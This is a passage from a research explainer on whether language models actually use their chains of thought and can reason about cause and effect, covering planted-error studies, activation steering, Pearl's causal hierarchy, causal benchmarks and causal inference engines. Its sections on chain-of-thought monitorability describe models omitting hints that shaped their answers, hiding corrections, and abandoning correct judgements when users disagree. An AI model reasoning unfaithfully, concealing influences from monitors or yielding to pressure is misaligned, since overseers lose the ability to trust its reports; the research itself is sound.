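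The kinds of alteration also differed between the tests, so Jia and Mu ran the missing combinations. Inserting false claims into GSM8K solutions misled Gemma in 6.5% of cases, and changing numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard misled it in 64.5%. On MMLU, where the format and the kinds of alteration were the same throughout, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. In a regression, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of alteration for 0.8%. But the kind of alteration mattered much more on multistep arithmetic, where false claims misled Gemma in only 18.6% of cases, 46 points less than changed numbers did. A wrong number damages a calculation directly, while a false remark about the answer is easier to ignore.

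A model near the limit of its ability might go wrong after any interruption, so a wrong final answer doesn't prove that it followed the planted error. Jia and Mu found that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the planted wording than those that ignored the error, which suggests that the error was often the cause. Early errors led to wrong answers more often than late ones, in 33.5% of cases when planted a quarter of the way through the chain and 22.5% when planted three-quarters of the way through.

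The 40.9% figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong when they were words or option letters. Two people relabelled a random sample by hand and found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found rates of 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, so the order of the three tests holds, but the gap between the two harder ones shrinks. Jia and Mu also caution that they defined difficulty by the model's own accuracy, so they cannot separate a hard task from a weak model. Their models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

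DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model trained to reason at length, followed far fewer of the errors, and the rate at which it followed them didn't rise steadily as its accuracy fell. Jia and Mu think reasoning training taught it to check itself. But they altered only steps in the final solution, which the model writes after its long thinking section. If that section was still in the input, the model could have found the correct values there without checking anything.

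*Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) provides the closest evidence for larger models. It tested 13 models by giving them partial solutions to GSM8K questions containing a calculation error, such as 9 × 4 = 15. Accuracy was 58 points lower than with error-free partial solutions for Ministral 3B, 35 points lower for Llama 3.1 8B, and only 7 points lower for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost no accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash called one planted error a typo and recalculated. Jia and Mu's account predicts these results, since school mathematics is easy for large models. The results don't show how much those models depend on their written steps when a problem is hard for them.

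### Can researchers make a model use its steps?

If a model's activations show whether it is about to follow a planted error, changing them might change what it does. Jia and Mu trained simple classifiers on Gemma's activations around the altered step, and the best one predicted with 86% accuracy whether the model would follow the error. They then tried steering the model by adding a fixed pattern, which their classifier had picked out, to its activations as it wrote.

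Steering Gemma's activations mostly failed to change whether it followed the error. Across 11,556 steered continuations, a single activation pattern worked no better than a random one. In the main test, none of the 726 continuations from cases where Gemma had ignored the error became wrong. With eight patterns combined at the strongest setting, 14 of the 57 continuations that had followed the error stopped following it. So a classifier can detect a behaviour from activations that don't control it, at least not in this simple way.

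Zhao, Sun and colleagues had more success with a different pattern, the average difference between activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding this pattern to the altered step itself led to a wrong answer in about half the cases where the model had previously ignored the error. Adding random patterns did so in at most 4%. Subtracting the chosen pattern often made models disregard errors they had followed, but subtracting random patterns also worked in 76.5% of cases on one test, compared with 91.2% for the chosen pattern. The researchers report results from whichever layer worked best.

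The two studies differ in how they found the pattern, where they added it and whether the model answered at once or kept writing. Nobody has tested which of these differences explains the conflicting results. For now, steering is not a dependable way to make a model reason from what it has written.

### What the text leaves out

A step in the chain of thought can influence the answer and still misrepresent how the model reached it. Researchers usually test for this by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reviews several such experiments. In one from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that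 position for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought gave other reasons for the chosen option and never mentioned the pattern.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models in 2025 by putting an answer in the prompt. Given a trigonometry question with the hint "the answer is 4", one model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, using a spurious step to turn 0.8 into 4. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Jia and Mu, citing the same study, put the rate below 20%. By either account, most of the chains of thought omitted a hint that had helped determine the answer.

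These experiments compare answers with and without the hint, so they are strong evidence that a chain of thought can omit something that affected the answer. They are weaker evidence about everyday use, because the researchers chose hints that would sway the models. An omission doesn't show that everything else in the chain is false. An answer might depend on both a hint and a real calculation, with only the calculation appearing in the chain.

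Models also omit their own corrections. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought in which the model gives a triangle's longest side as 16, then calculates the perimeter with the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change. The written steps would give the wrong perimeter, so the model must have found the 13 some other way. Researchers who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found that its explanation of how it adds two numbers also doesn't match how it adds them.

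Mehrafarin and colleagues looked in a model's activations for information that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. They saved the activations at each word of a step-by-step solution and inserted them, one at a time, into a run in which the same model had to answer the same question directly. For 99.5% of GSM8K questions, at least one insertion led Llama 3.1 8B to the right answer, including nearly all the questions it had got wrong with a written chain of thought.

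This result is less impressive than it sounds, because each question allowed a very large number of insertions, one for every word at every other layer, and counted as a success if any one of them worked. Within any one layer, between 18% and 33% of insertions worked on average. The most successful ones came from verbs and names, not numbers, and tended to make the model write out its reasoning. Some may therefore have done little more than switch the model from answering directly to working step by step, without supplying any part of the solution.

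Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and they worry that people rely on it anyway. They estimate that a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 medical papers. They require an explanation to be sound, to have caused the answer and to disclose every relevant influence, a demanding standard that even an accurate record of a bad method would fail. They still recommend using chains of thought to communicate with people, if researchers verify them with experiments on the model's internals. One such approach checks each written step against a graph of the computation behind it.

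### Hard problems and the need to write

Despite all this, the limits on what a transformer can compute before it writes give us a good reason to read chains of thought. Pfau and colleagues point out that dots don't help with problems like tracking the five cups, where each result depends on the one before. Their dots worked because the model could compute all the pair sums at the same time. Adding more dots, up to any polynomial in the length of the input, leaves a transformer in the same complexity class, TC⁰. So if the conjecture about TC⁰ holds, a model that solves arbitrarily long versions of the cup problem must store intermediate results in its text.

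Jia and Mu's experiments suggest that something similar happens in practice, on much shorter problems. But the mathematics doesn't require the stored results to be in plain English. The model could write them in abbreviations or a private code, surrounded by any amount of unnecessary text. The argument is also strongest for long chains of dependent steps. A hint can influence a model without the model writing anything, so the argument gives no reason to expect that influence to appear in the text.

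A chain of thought's usefulness for supervision depends on what the supervisor is looking for, such as an attempt to cheat on a test. Monitorability is the degree to which a person or a program can detect this by reading the chain, which doesn't have to be a complete record of the model's reasoning. If a model acknowledges a planted hint in a quarter of cases, a reader learns something important in those cases, but the lack of an acknowledgment in the others isn't evidence that there was no hint.

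Jia and Mu are pessimistic about monitoring the chain of thought on both easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks the chain has little effect on the answer, so an error in it may be a false alarm. On hard tasks an error matters, but the model is likely to follow it before anyone intervenes. This delay is a serious problem for a model that takes actions as it writes, but less so for one that only gives an answer, because the user can check the chain before relying on the result.

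Valmeekam and colleagues think it unwise to rely on chains of thought in safety-critical work and would have an independent checker verify the solutions. Where such a checker exists, it can confirm that an answer is correct, but it cannot reveal a bad motive behind it. A chain of thought might reveal one, but Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders cannot easily investigate such changes because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought.

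## Can a model trained on text reason about cause and effect?

Unlike a sum such as 47 + 38, a question about cause and effect often doesn't contain all the information needed to answer it, and some kinds of data can't provide that information, however much there is. This gives critics an argument that doesn't depend on long puzzles or altered questions. A model might carry out every step perfectly and still lack the information that causal reasoning needs, because it learned from text and not from the world.

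### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, sorts questions into three levels. Association questions concern what tends to occur together, such as whether people who take a drug for high blood pressure are more likely to have normal blood pressure. Intervention questions concern the effect of an action, such as what would happen if a doctor gave the drug to everyone. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened otherwise. If Ann took the drug and her blood pressure is now normal, would it be normal if she hadn't taken it?

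Let X = 1 mean that a patient takes the drug, and Y = 1 that the patient's blood pressure is normal a year later. Then P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the proportion with normal blood pressure among those who happened to take the drug, while P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the proportion there would be if someone made every patient take it.

Suppose half of the patients take the drug, and 80% of them later have normal blood pressure, compared with 40% of the others. Perhaps patients took it at random and it works. Or perhaps it does nothing, and the patients who took it were the health-conscious half, who also exercise. The records would look the same in both cases, but giving the drug to everyone would have different results:

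| | Normal among takers | Normal among others | Normal if everyone took it | Normal if nobody took it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Drug does nothing | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

A structural causal model makes the difference explicit with an equation for how each variable depends on its causes:

$$\text{Drug works: } X = U_X,\quad Y = f(X, U_Y)$$
$$\text{Drug does nothing: } X = Z,\quad Y = g(Z, U_Y)$$

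Z records whether a patient is health-conscious, and the U terms stand for everything else that matters. To work out the effect of do(X = 1), we replace the equation for X with X = 1 and leave the others unchanged. If the drug does nothing, this replacement doesn't change Y, because X isn't in the equation for Y.

Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this result, the causal hierarchy theorem. They showed that observational data generally don't determine the answers to interventional questions unless someone adds assumptions about what causes what.

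Experimental results can similarly leave counterfactual questions unanswered. If the drug works, a trial will find that 80% of patients do well with it and 40% do well without it. Those figures fit a drug that helps 40% of patients and harms nobody, in which case half of the patients who took it and did well would have done well without it. They also fit a drug that helps 60% and harms 20%, in which case only a quarter would have. The equations distinguish these cases because they specify what would happen to each patient with and without the drug.

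### The case that models are causal parrots

Pearl holds that these limits apply to machine learning. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes his argument that a system which optimises some property of its data, "while making no reference to the world outside the data", stays at the level of association. In remarks that circulated in February 2026, he still maintained that larger models would not overcome these limits. When hospitals collect data on treatments, language models never see it. They learn from what doctors write about it, and the doctors already have a model of how the disease and the treatment work.

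Training text is full of causal claims, so a model doesn't have to infer from measurements that temperature falls with altitude. It can learn this from Wikipedia. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem, since text can supply the causal assumptions that measurements lack. One of their examples is the correlation of 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption and their Nobel prizes per head. National wealth could plausibly explain both. A model trained on this explanation can predict how eating more chocolate would affect a country's number of Nobel prizes, although it has only observed sentences.

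They formalise the idea as a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables are causal facts about another system. Observing those variables is enough to answer interventional questions about that system. They then conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it minimised the training error. They acknowledge that they cannot prove this, because it isn't feasible to trace the source of every fact or show that repeating it minimised the error.

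Zečević and colleagues' own tests count against the strongest form of their conjecture. They asked 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right, worse than the 75% it would have scored by always answering yes, but it got every question right when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-4 needed no examples, though it may have seen the questions in training. With examples, GPT-4 also correctly answered all 15 questions in another set, several of them about invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". No training document could have contained what a Quab causes, so GPT-4 must have applied a rule to the relations in the prompt. Zečević and colleagues reply that a model given worked examples may only be mirroring them, which is possible but different from reciting a causal fact.

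The conjecture fits early evidence about models' knowledge of the real world better. *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Bauer and colleagues, 2023) judged that models could answer questions from existing causal knowledge, like a combination of experts in different fields, but could not yet discover new knowledge. According to Lampinen and colleagues, work by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues also concerned what models know about real-world causes, and suggested using that knowledge as a starting point for causal analysis. Neither finding requires a model to infer anything about an unfamiliar system.

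### Learning from other people's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues reply to Pearl more directly. The results of an experiment are still experimental data, rather than observational data, when someone only reads about them. The web contains reports of clinical trials, accounts of programmers changing one line at a time to find a bug, and explanations of what the results meant. The hierarchy theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to a model trained on such text. It does apply when the model has only a new table of observations, but then it applies to a human statistician too. Nobody could tell from the 80% and 40% figures alone whether the blood pressure drug works.

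Experiments can reveal what causes what, and Lampinen and colleagues showed that a system can learn to run them by imitation. They trained a transformer on records of an expert working with systems of five variables, A to E. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. They then gave the transformer new systems in which E depended mainly on D. It ran its own experiments, discovered the link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were also closer to the best strategy than choices based on correlations would have been.

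They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next token. It played a text game in which colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, and the player could alter objects to find out which feature mattered. The prompt contained four worked examples, which covered only two of the three features. Chinchilla could then handle games that depended on the third, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

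So learning from text doesn't prevent a model from discovering causal facts that its training data never contained, provided it can act. However, the systems in these experiments were small and allowed few actions. Other evidence suggests that interventional data alone don't teach models to infer causal effects correctly. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) trained models on artificial worlds where X and Y were negatively correlated even though X had a positive effect on Y. Raising the share of interventional data from zero to 100% in six steps didn't steadily improve the models' accuracy on the sign of the effect, which was 0.5 with no interventional data and 0.4 with only interventional data.

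### Inferring causes from correlations

With the right assumptions, observations can sometimes reveal the direction of cause and effect. Suppose rain and a garden sprinkler each correlate with wet grass but not with each other. If no other factors are involved and no influences cancel out, both must cause the wet grass, because if wet grass caused either of them, rain and the sprinkler would correlate.

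*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a collection of more than 200,000 problems of this kind. Each problem lists which variables correlate and which are independent, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows. The variables are letters, so the model can't answer by recalling causal facts. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) report that GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29.1 out of 100 (F1 penalises both missed and mistaken claims). A much smaller model, LLaMA-7B, reached 92.0 after training on about 206,000 examples. But models trained this way scored far worse when researchers renamed the variables, which is strong evidence that they had learned the wording of the problems instead of a procedure for solving them.

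*Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) turns the steps of the PC algorithm, a standard method for causal discovery, into a series of questions for a language model. The algorithm first works out which variables are directly linked, then which links must point in a particular direction. Each prompt included the model's answers to the earlier questions. This improved the results of five models, and the improvement held when the researchers renamed variables or paraphrased questions. The models could evidently carry out the individual steps, even though they didn't combine them without prompting.

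Roy and Parbhoo argue that ordinary training cannot close this gap. They consider predictors that score an answer by its similarity to earlier examples, and prove that

$$s(x, y^+) - s(x, y^-) \le B\kappa\sqrt{2\delta}$$

The left side is the difference between the scores of a correct and an incorrect answer to problem x. B and κ limit the size of the predictor's weights and features, and δ measures how different the two cases are. As problems get larger, a right and a wrong answer may differ by only a few words in a long text, so δ shrinks and the predictor can hardly separate them. The proof assumes that training barely changes a network's internal features, so it doesn't cover a model that learns new ones.

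Their alternative is to have the model propose several causal graphs and then answer small questions such as "does C change if someone sets A?" A separate program raises the probability of the graphs that match each answer. If the program assumes that one answer in ten is wrong, each answer multiplies the odds of a matching graph against a non-matching one by nine. On Corr2Cause, this method raised the score of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, from 34.2 to 93.2.

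Nobody intervenes on anything here, although Roy and Parbhoo present this as a contrast between passive data and active intervention. The model answers every question from the same list of correlations. If two graphs imply the same list, its answers add no information for choosing between them. The paper's main illustration is such a pair, a chain (A → B → C) and a fork (A ← B → C). In both, A and C correlate but become independent once B is known. Lampinen and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, got new data by acting on the system. Roy and Parbhoo's gain on Corr2Cause looks more like Sgouritsa and colleagues' result, in which smaller questions helped models work out what a list of correlations implies.

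Roy and Parbhoo also tested their method on problems with up to 24 variables, and the correct answer to all of them was no. Their method was 83.2% accurate and the models they had trained did much worse, but a program that always answered no would have scored 100%.

### Questions that give away the answer

Besides using letters, researchers can keep remembered facts from helping a model by testing it on material newer than the model. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this purpose, Causal Probe 2024, and concluded that models struggled in unseen contexts and relied mainly on causal knowledge from their training data.

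CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, covers all three of Pearl's levels. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), they used software to generate 10,000 questions from causal graphs, calculate the answers, and put the questions into ordinary language. A typical question describes which variables affect which, gives some probabilities, and asks for a yes or no. When the researchers replaced the nouns with nonsense words, the models did about as well as before, so their scores didn't come from remembered facts about the subject matter.

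Recent reasoning models regularly exceed 90% on such questions. But Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that the questions contain other clues to the answer. In the blood pressure example, a CLadder question might state that 80% of patients who took the drug had normal blood pressure, compared with 40% of the rest, and then ask whether taking it would raise the chance of normal blood pressure. For this type of question, comparing the two figures nearly always gives the expected answer, whatever the causal graph. A model can therefore answer a question about intervention correctly by using only association. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) reports the same weakness in questions sampled from structural causal models, where a surprisingly high proportion needed only a calculation from a lower level.

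Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on surface features of the questions, and it got 87% right. When they removed the causal graph and the background conditions, which are needed to determine the answer, five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. With some or all of the probabilities removed, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about zero.

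Clarke and colleagues are too strict when they argue that a model doing formal causal reasoning would have fallen to chance without the probabilities. If a question gives only one of two probabilities and it is 90%, the missing one is probably lower. If both probabilities were equally likely to take any value, guessing this way would be right 75% of the time, so a good reasoner forced to answer would also beat chance. This defence doesn't work when all the probabilities are missing, and it doesn't explain why "hard" should matter.

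The researchers think the models probably learned patterns from CLadder questions in their training data. They cite another study in which o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked to. Four open-weight models that had probably not been trained on the questions scored between 52% and 64%, and all four exceeded 80% after training on 2,000 examples. But those four were also small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models that score above 90% are both more capable and more likely to have been trained on the questions, so the comparison is confounded.

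However, the frontier models don't seem to use the same combination of clues as the random forest, as Clarke and colleagues acknowledge. On CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions with similar wording, every frontier model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. The forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. The frontier models' CLadder scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning, but nobody has shown exactly what produces them.

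### Judging causal claims in realistic cases

*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,147 short cases that resemble the causal claims people meet in medicine, finance or sport. Each case contains enough information for a model to judge the claim without knowing the subject. In one, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. A good answer rejects the claim that the ball improves their scores and asks for a comparison between equally skilled players. Other cases describe sound evidence, such as a randomised trial.

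A test needs both supported and unsupported claims, because otherwise a model can look careful by rejecting everything. In a sample of 100 cases, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 40% of the supported ones. GPT-5.2 rejected 100% of the unsupported claims and accepted 90% of the supported ones. On 1,360 cases in which a correlation wrongly suggested a cause, GPT-5.2 accepted the claim 3.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.5%. These low rates are less impressive than they look, because the right answer was always to reject the claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also helped to check the cases, so those it misjudged were less likely to be kept.

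Models did much worse on a different set of 1,000 cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the flaw in 87.2% of them, but in 55.2% of all cases it identified the flaw and then gave a final answer that ignored it. The other four models did this about half the time. Like the decorative steps in a chain of thought, a correct diagnosis often made no difference to the answer. The contrast with the 1.5% figure suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of cases, and perhaps on how the question was asked.

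Models also gave up correct causal judgements when a user disagreed. In 304 cases about intervention, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 98.0% to 61.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 87.8% to 84.5% for GPT-5.2. These reversals don't show that the original answers came from pattern completion.

Counterfactual cases were harder. In one, the model must judge whether the Portland basketball team would have won six championships if it had signed Michael Jordan, who won six with Chicago. The correct answer is that the case doesn't give enough information to decide, because the teammates, coaches and injuries would have been different. With three possible answers, GPT-4 Turbo judged 71.5% of 200 counterfactual cases correctly and GPT-5.2 judged 59.5%. Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 too often called a claim undecidable when the case did give enough information, while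 GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 tended to invent causes that weren't in the case.

In *CausalityCheck*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) generated several different tasks from an existing set of causal questions to see whether a model that gets one task right can also handle the others. Across 18 models, they found that models persistently misidentified the chain of causes and relied on what experience suggests instead of reasoning from the case.

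Newer models differ widely on questions about intervention. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do data science, GPT-6, Gemini, Anthropic's Fable and Kimi K3 all scored 100% on questions about association. On intervention, GPT-6 scored 100%, Gemini 62.7%, Fable 54.8% and Kimi K3 35.7%. Because these tasks involve analysing data, a low score could reflect poor causal judgement or a mistake in the analysis.

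## What does a causal inference engine add?

When a language model answers a causal question incorrectly, it may have misjudged what causes what or made a mistake in the calculation. A causal inference engine is software that takes over the calculation. It receives a causal graph, a question and a table of data, works out whether the answer can be calculated from the data and, if so, calculates it. The language model still has to draw the graph, put the question into a form the engine accepts, and explain the result.

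Several systems combine a language model with causal inference tools. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes ORCA, which connects a model to causal inference packages such as DoWhy, and CATE-B, which draws the causal graph and selects the variables to adjust for. The survey *Causal MAS* (2025) includes Causal-Copilot, in which a language model interprets the user's question and prepares the data, and a separate module picks a statistical method from a large library. Sawarni and colleagues say that developers usually test such systems on internal or synthetic tasks.

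### From a question to an estimate

Suppose a user has the records of 700 kidney-stone cases and asks which of two treatments works better. The success rates, a standard example in statistics, are:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

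Treatment A did better on small stones and on large ones, but B did better overall. This reversal, an instance of Simpson's paradox, happened because 75% of A's cases were large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with 23% of B's.

The model first proposes the variables and the arrows between them. Here it should draw arrows from stone size and treatment to success, and another from stone size to treatment, because doctors tended to choose A for large stones. It then states the query: how would the success rate differ if every patient received A instead of B?

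Next, the engine checks whether the records can answer that query, a step called identification. This is difficult because doctors chose the treatments, so the two groups of patients differed from the start. Pearl's backdoor criterion is a common test of whether adjustment can correct for this difference. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) built it into a program in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*. The engine deletes every arrow that leaves the treatment, then checks whether treatment and outcome are still connected when it holds a proposed set of variables fixed. If they are, the set fails, because part of their correlation may not be an effect of the treatment. The set also fails if it includes anything that the treatment affects.

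In the kidney-stone graph, treatment and success are still connected through stone size after the deletion, so the overall success rates are misleading. Holding stone size fixed breaks this connection, so the engine can adjust for stone size. If the records didn't include stone size, no set of variables would pass the test, and the engine should report that it cannot estimate the effect from these data.

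To estimate the effect, the engine compares the treatments within each size group and weights each comparison by the group's share of all cases:

$$\text{effect} = \sum_{z} w_z\,(a_z - b_z)$$

Here z is the size group, a_z and b_z are the success rates of treatments A and B in that group, and w_z is the group's share of all cases. Small stones make up 51% of the cases and large stones 49%. If every patient received A, the estimated success rate would be 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3%. For B it would be 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 77.9%. After adjustment, A is 5.4 points ahead instead of 4.6 points behind.

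Finally, the model reports the result in ordinary language. A good report would say that the estimate assumes stone size is the only thing that influenced both the choice of treatment and its success. It would also say that, with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for A's advantage runs from about −1 to 12 percentage points, so the records favour A but are also consistent with no difference between the treatments.

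### One arrow the wrong way

Suppose the model draws an arrow from treatment to stone size, perhaps on the assumption that the treatments shrink stones. The engine again deletes the arrows that leave the treatment, but this time nothing still connects treatment and success, so there is nothing to adjust for. It also doesn't adjust for stone size, because treatment affects stone size in this graph. That rule is generally sensible, because if a treatment worked by shrinking stones, comparing only patients whose stones ended up the same size would hide part of its benefit. The engine therefore compares the overall success rates and reports that B is 4.6 points better, which is the wrong ranking even though the calculation is valid for this graph.

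The records cannot reveal this mistake, because both graphs link every pair of variables directly and so either could produce any pattern of successes and failures. The direction of the arrow depends on when doctors measured the stones. If they measured them before treatment, the treatment can't have affected the measurement, but a column labelled "stone size" doesn't show when that was. The engine also cannot detect a missing variable. If doctors preferred A for younger patients, and younger patients recovered more often, then adjusting for stone size alone would make A look better than it is.

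The engine does make the mistake easier to find. A doctor who sees the graph can object to a single arrow without checking any of the statistics. In a chain of thought, the model might never state the assumption that the arrow represents.

Some software tries to infer the causal graph from data, and a language model can add background knowledge that the data lack. *CauScientist* (2026) combined the two on Alarm, a network often used to test such software. The resulting graph would need about 17.8 links added, removed or reversed to match the true one, compared with 19.4 for the software alone and 61.8 for the model alone. The improvement over the software is small, and the model may have seen Alarm in training, since the network is public.

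### When models choose the design and write the code

Sawarni and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.3 designs an analysis, using 174 causal questions about real datasets from political science papers and textbooks. The model, which could run Python code, had to name the general strategy, the treatment, the outcome and the variables to adjust for, and then estimate the effect. It chose the right strategy for 81% of the questions but got every part of the design right for only 38%. In 42 of the 108 incorrect designs, it left out a variable it needed to adjust for, the same error that results from reversing the arrow in the kidney-stone graph. In 10, it adjusted for a variable it should not have, such as an effect of the treatment.

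The 38% figure probably understates the model's ability. In 28 designs of one type, the model gave the effect the wrong technical name, which need not change the estimate. It chose the right variables to adjust for in 71% of the questions, and 83% of its estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval of the reference answer. A flawed design can produce a good estimate, but someone with a new dataset has no reference answer, so they can't tell whether a flaw was harmless.

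In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) asked models to write their own analysis programs for simulated data. Of 426 programs that ran without an error message, 15.5% failed to produce the intended estimate, even though an estimate could be off by as much as half the reference value and still pass. With a tolerance of 10%, the failure rate was 27.2%.

In a further experiment, nine models each read a description of a real study, committed to a design, and then applied that design to simulated data with the same structure. They recovered both the effect and its standard error in 15.0% of cases. When the researchers replaced the models' designs with reference designs and specified technical conventions, such as how to calculate the standard error, this rose to only 51.5%.

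Most of those remaining failures were programs that didn't run. When a model's program ran with both designs, the reference design raised the success rate from 35.9% to 98.5%, though these were probably the easier cases. The rules allowed only basic Python packages, so the models had to program the statistical methods themselves, and some ran out of tokens. A causal engine would supply tested code for these methods, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test one. They also used Claude models to build the reference designs, and the two Claude models they tested did best with those designs. Without those two models, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 39.4%. On the two newest pairs of studies and datasets, only the Claude models improved.

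*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) provides more direct evidence of what statistical software adds. The workflow's developers kept the analysis plan fixed and varied the tools available to Claude Sonnet 4.6. On every dataset, the model was far more accurate with the full set of tools than with only a prompt. With those tools, it was competitive with 44 other methods on simulated data from a 2016 competition, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in about 95% of datasets. Because the developers fixed the plan, the comparison shows that the tools improve estimation, but it doesn't show whether they help a model draw the right graph.

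### Getting the model to use a graph

A causal graph can also help a model without an engine. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, tested this on Corr2Cause, where models judge causal claims from lists of correlations. The model wrote a graph in a fixed format, with an arrow where the correlations determine the direction of an effect and a plain line where they don't. It was then given its graph back and checked the claim against it. This raised the F1 score of Qwen3.5-27B from 77.5 to 86.5, averaged over three runs. The baseline had instructions for the same causal discovery algorithm but wrote its reasoning as ordinary text and answered in one turn.

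The extra turn doesn't explain the gain. When the model wrote its first-turn analysis in prose instead of as a graph, it scored 67.6, below the baseline's 73.0 in the same experiment. To test whether the model used the graph, Sun and colleagues replaced it with another valid graph that implied the opposite answer. The model changed its answer in 90% of cases, compared with 1% when they only reordered the entries, so it clearly relied on the graph in that test. But the researchers had hidden the original list of correlations. When the list was visible and contradicted the new graph, the model switched to the new graph's answer in only 28% of cases.

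Most of the remaining errors came from building the graph. In a sample of 128 problems, replacing the model's graphs with correct ones raised accuracy from 93.0% to 96.9%, and the entire gain came from six problems where the model had produced no usable graph. Sun and colleagues made the correct graphs with ordinary software, which can build them exactly from the list of correlations. Someone who wanted only the answers would probably do better to use that software. The method also failed on puzzles about family relationships, where two versions of GPT-5.6 got 18% and 22% right with graphs but 71% and 55% with prose.

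Vaidya and colleagues used software to choose among several answers from the same model. Their program checks each answer's graph, query, proposed set of variables to adjust for, calculation and final result, and picks the answer that passes the most checks. The usual method is to take a vote, which can fail when a question has more than one right answer. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right but divided equally among four adjustment sets, and the other 40% all make the same mistake. Each right answer gets 15% of the vote, so the wrong one wins with 40%.

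With eight candidates per question, the program chose a right answer 42.1% of the time, compared with about 30% for voting, for a model trained to score answers, and for the model's own stated confidence. Part of the improvement comes from the test's design, because the program had the correct graph and applied the same criterion as the grading. Its gain over voting fell from 14.7 points with the correct graph to 11.5 when the researchers reversed 10% of the arrows, and to 10.4 when they altered a quarter of them. The program cannot help when all eight candidates are wrong.

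In another experiment, the models had to extract the graph from a text. The researchers compared two methods. The first checked each candidate against its own graph. The second, which was closer to the kidney-stone pipeline, used software to extract one graph from the model's attempts and solve the problem exactly. When the text stated the causal relations clearly, the exact solver got between 93% and 97% right, and checking candidates got between 82% and 84%. When the text was a story with distracting details, the two methods were about equal, with the exact solver at 84% and checking candidates at 86%. These figures exclude more than a third of the problems, which had no usable graph. Across all the problems, the share of exactly correct graphs fell from 39% for the clearest texts to 6% for the stories. A graph can have errors that don't affect the question, but Vaidya and colleagues warn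 that one missing arrow from a common cause can reverse the answer.

### Training on simulators

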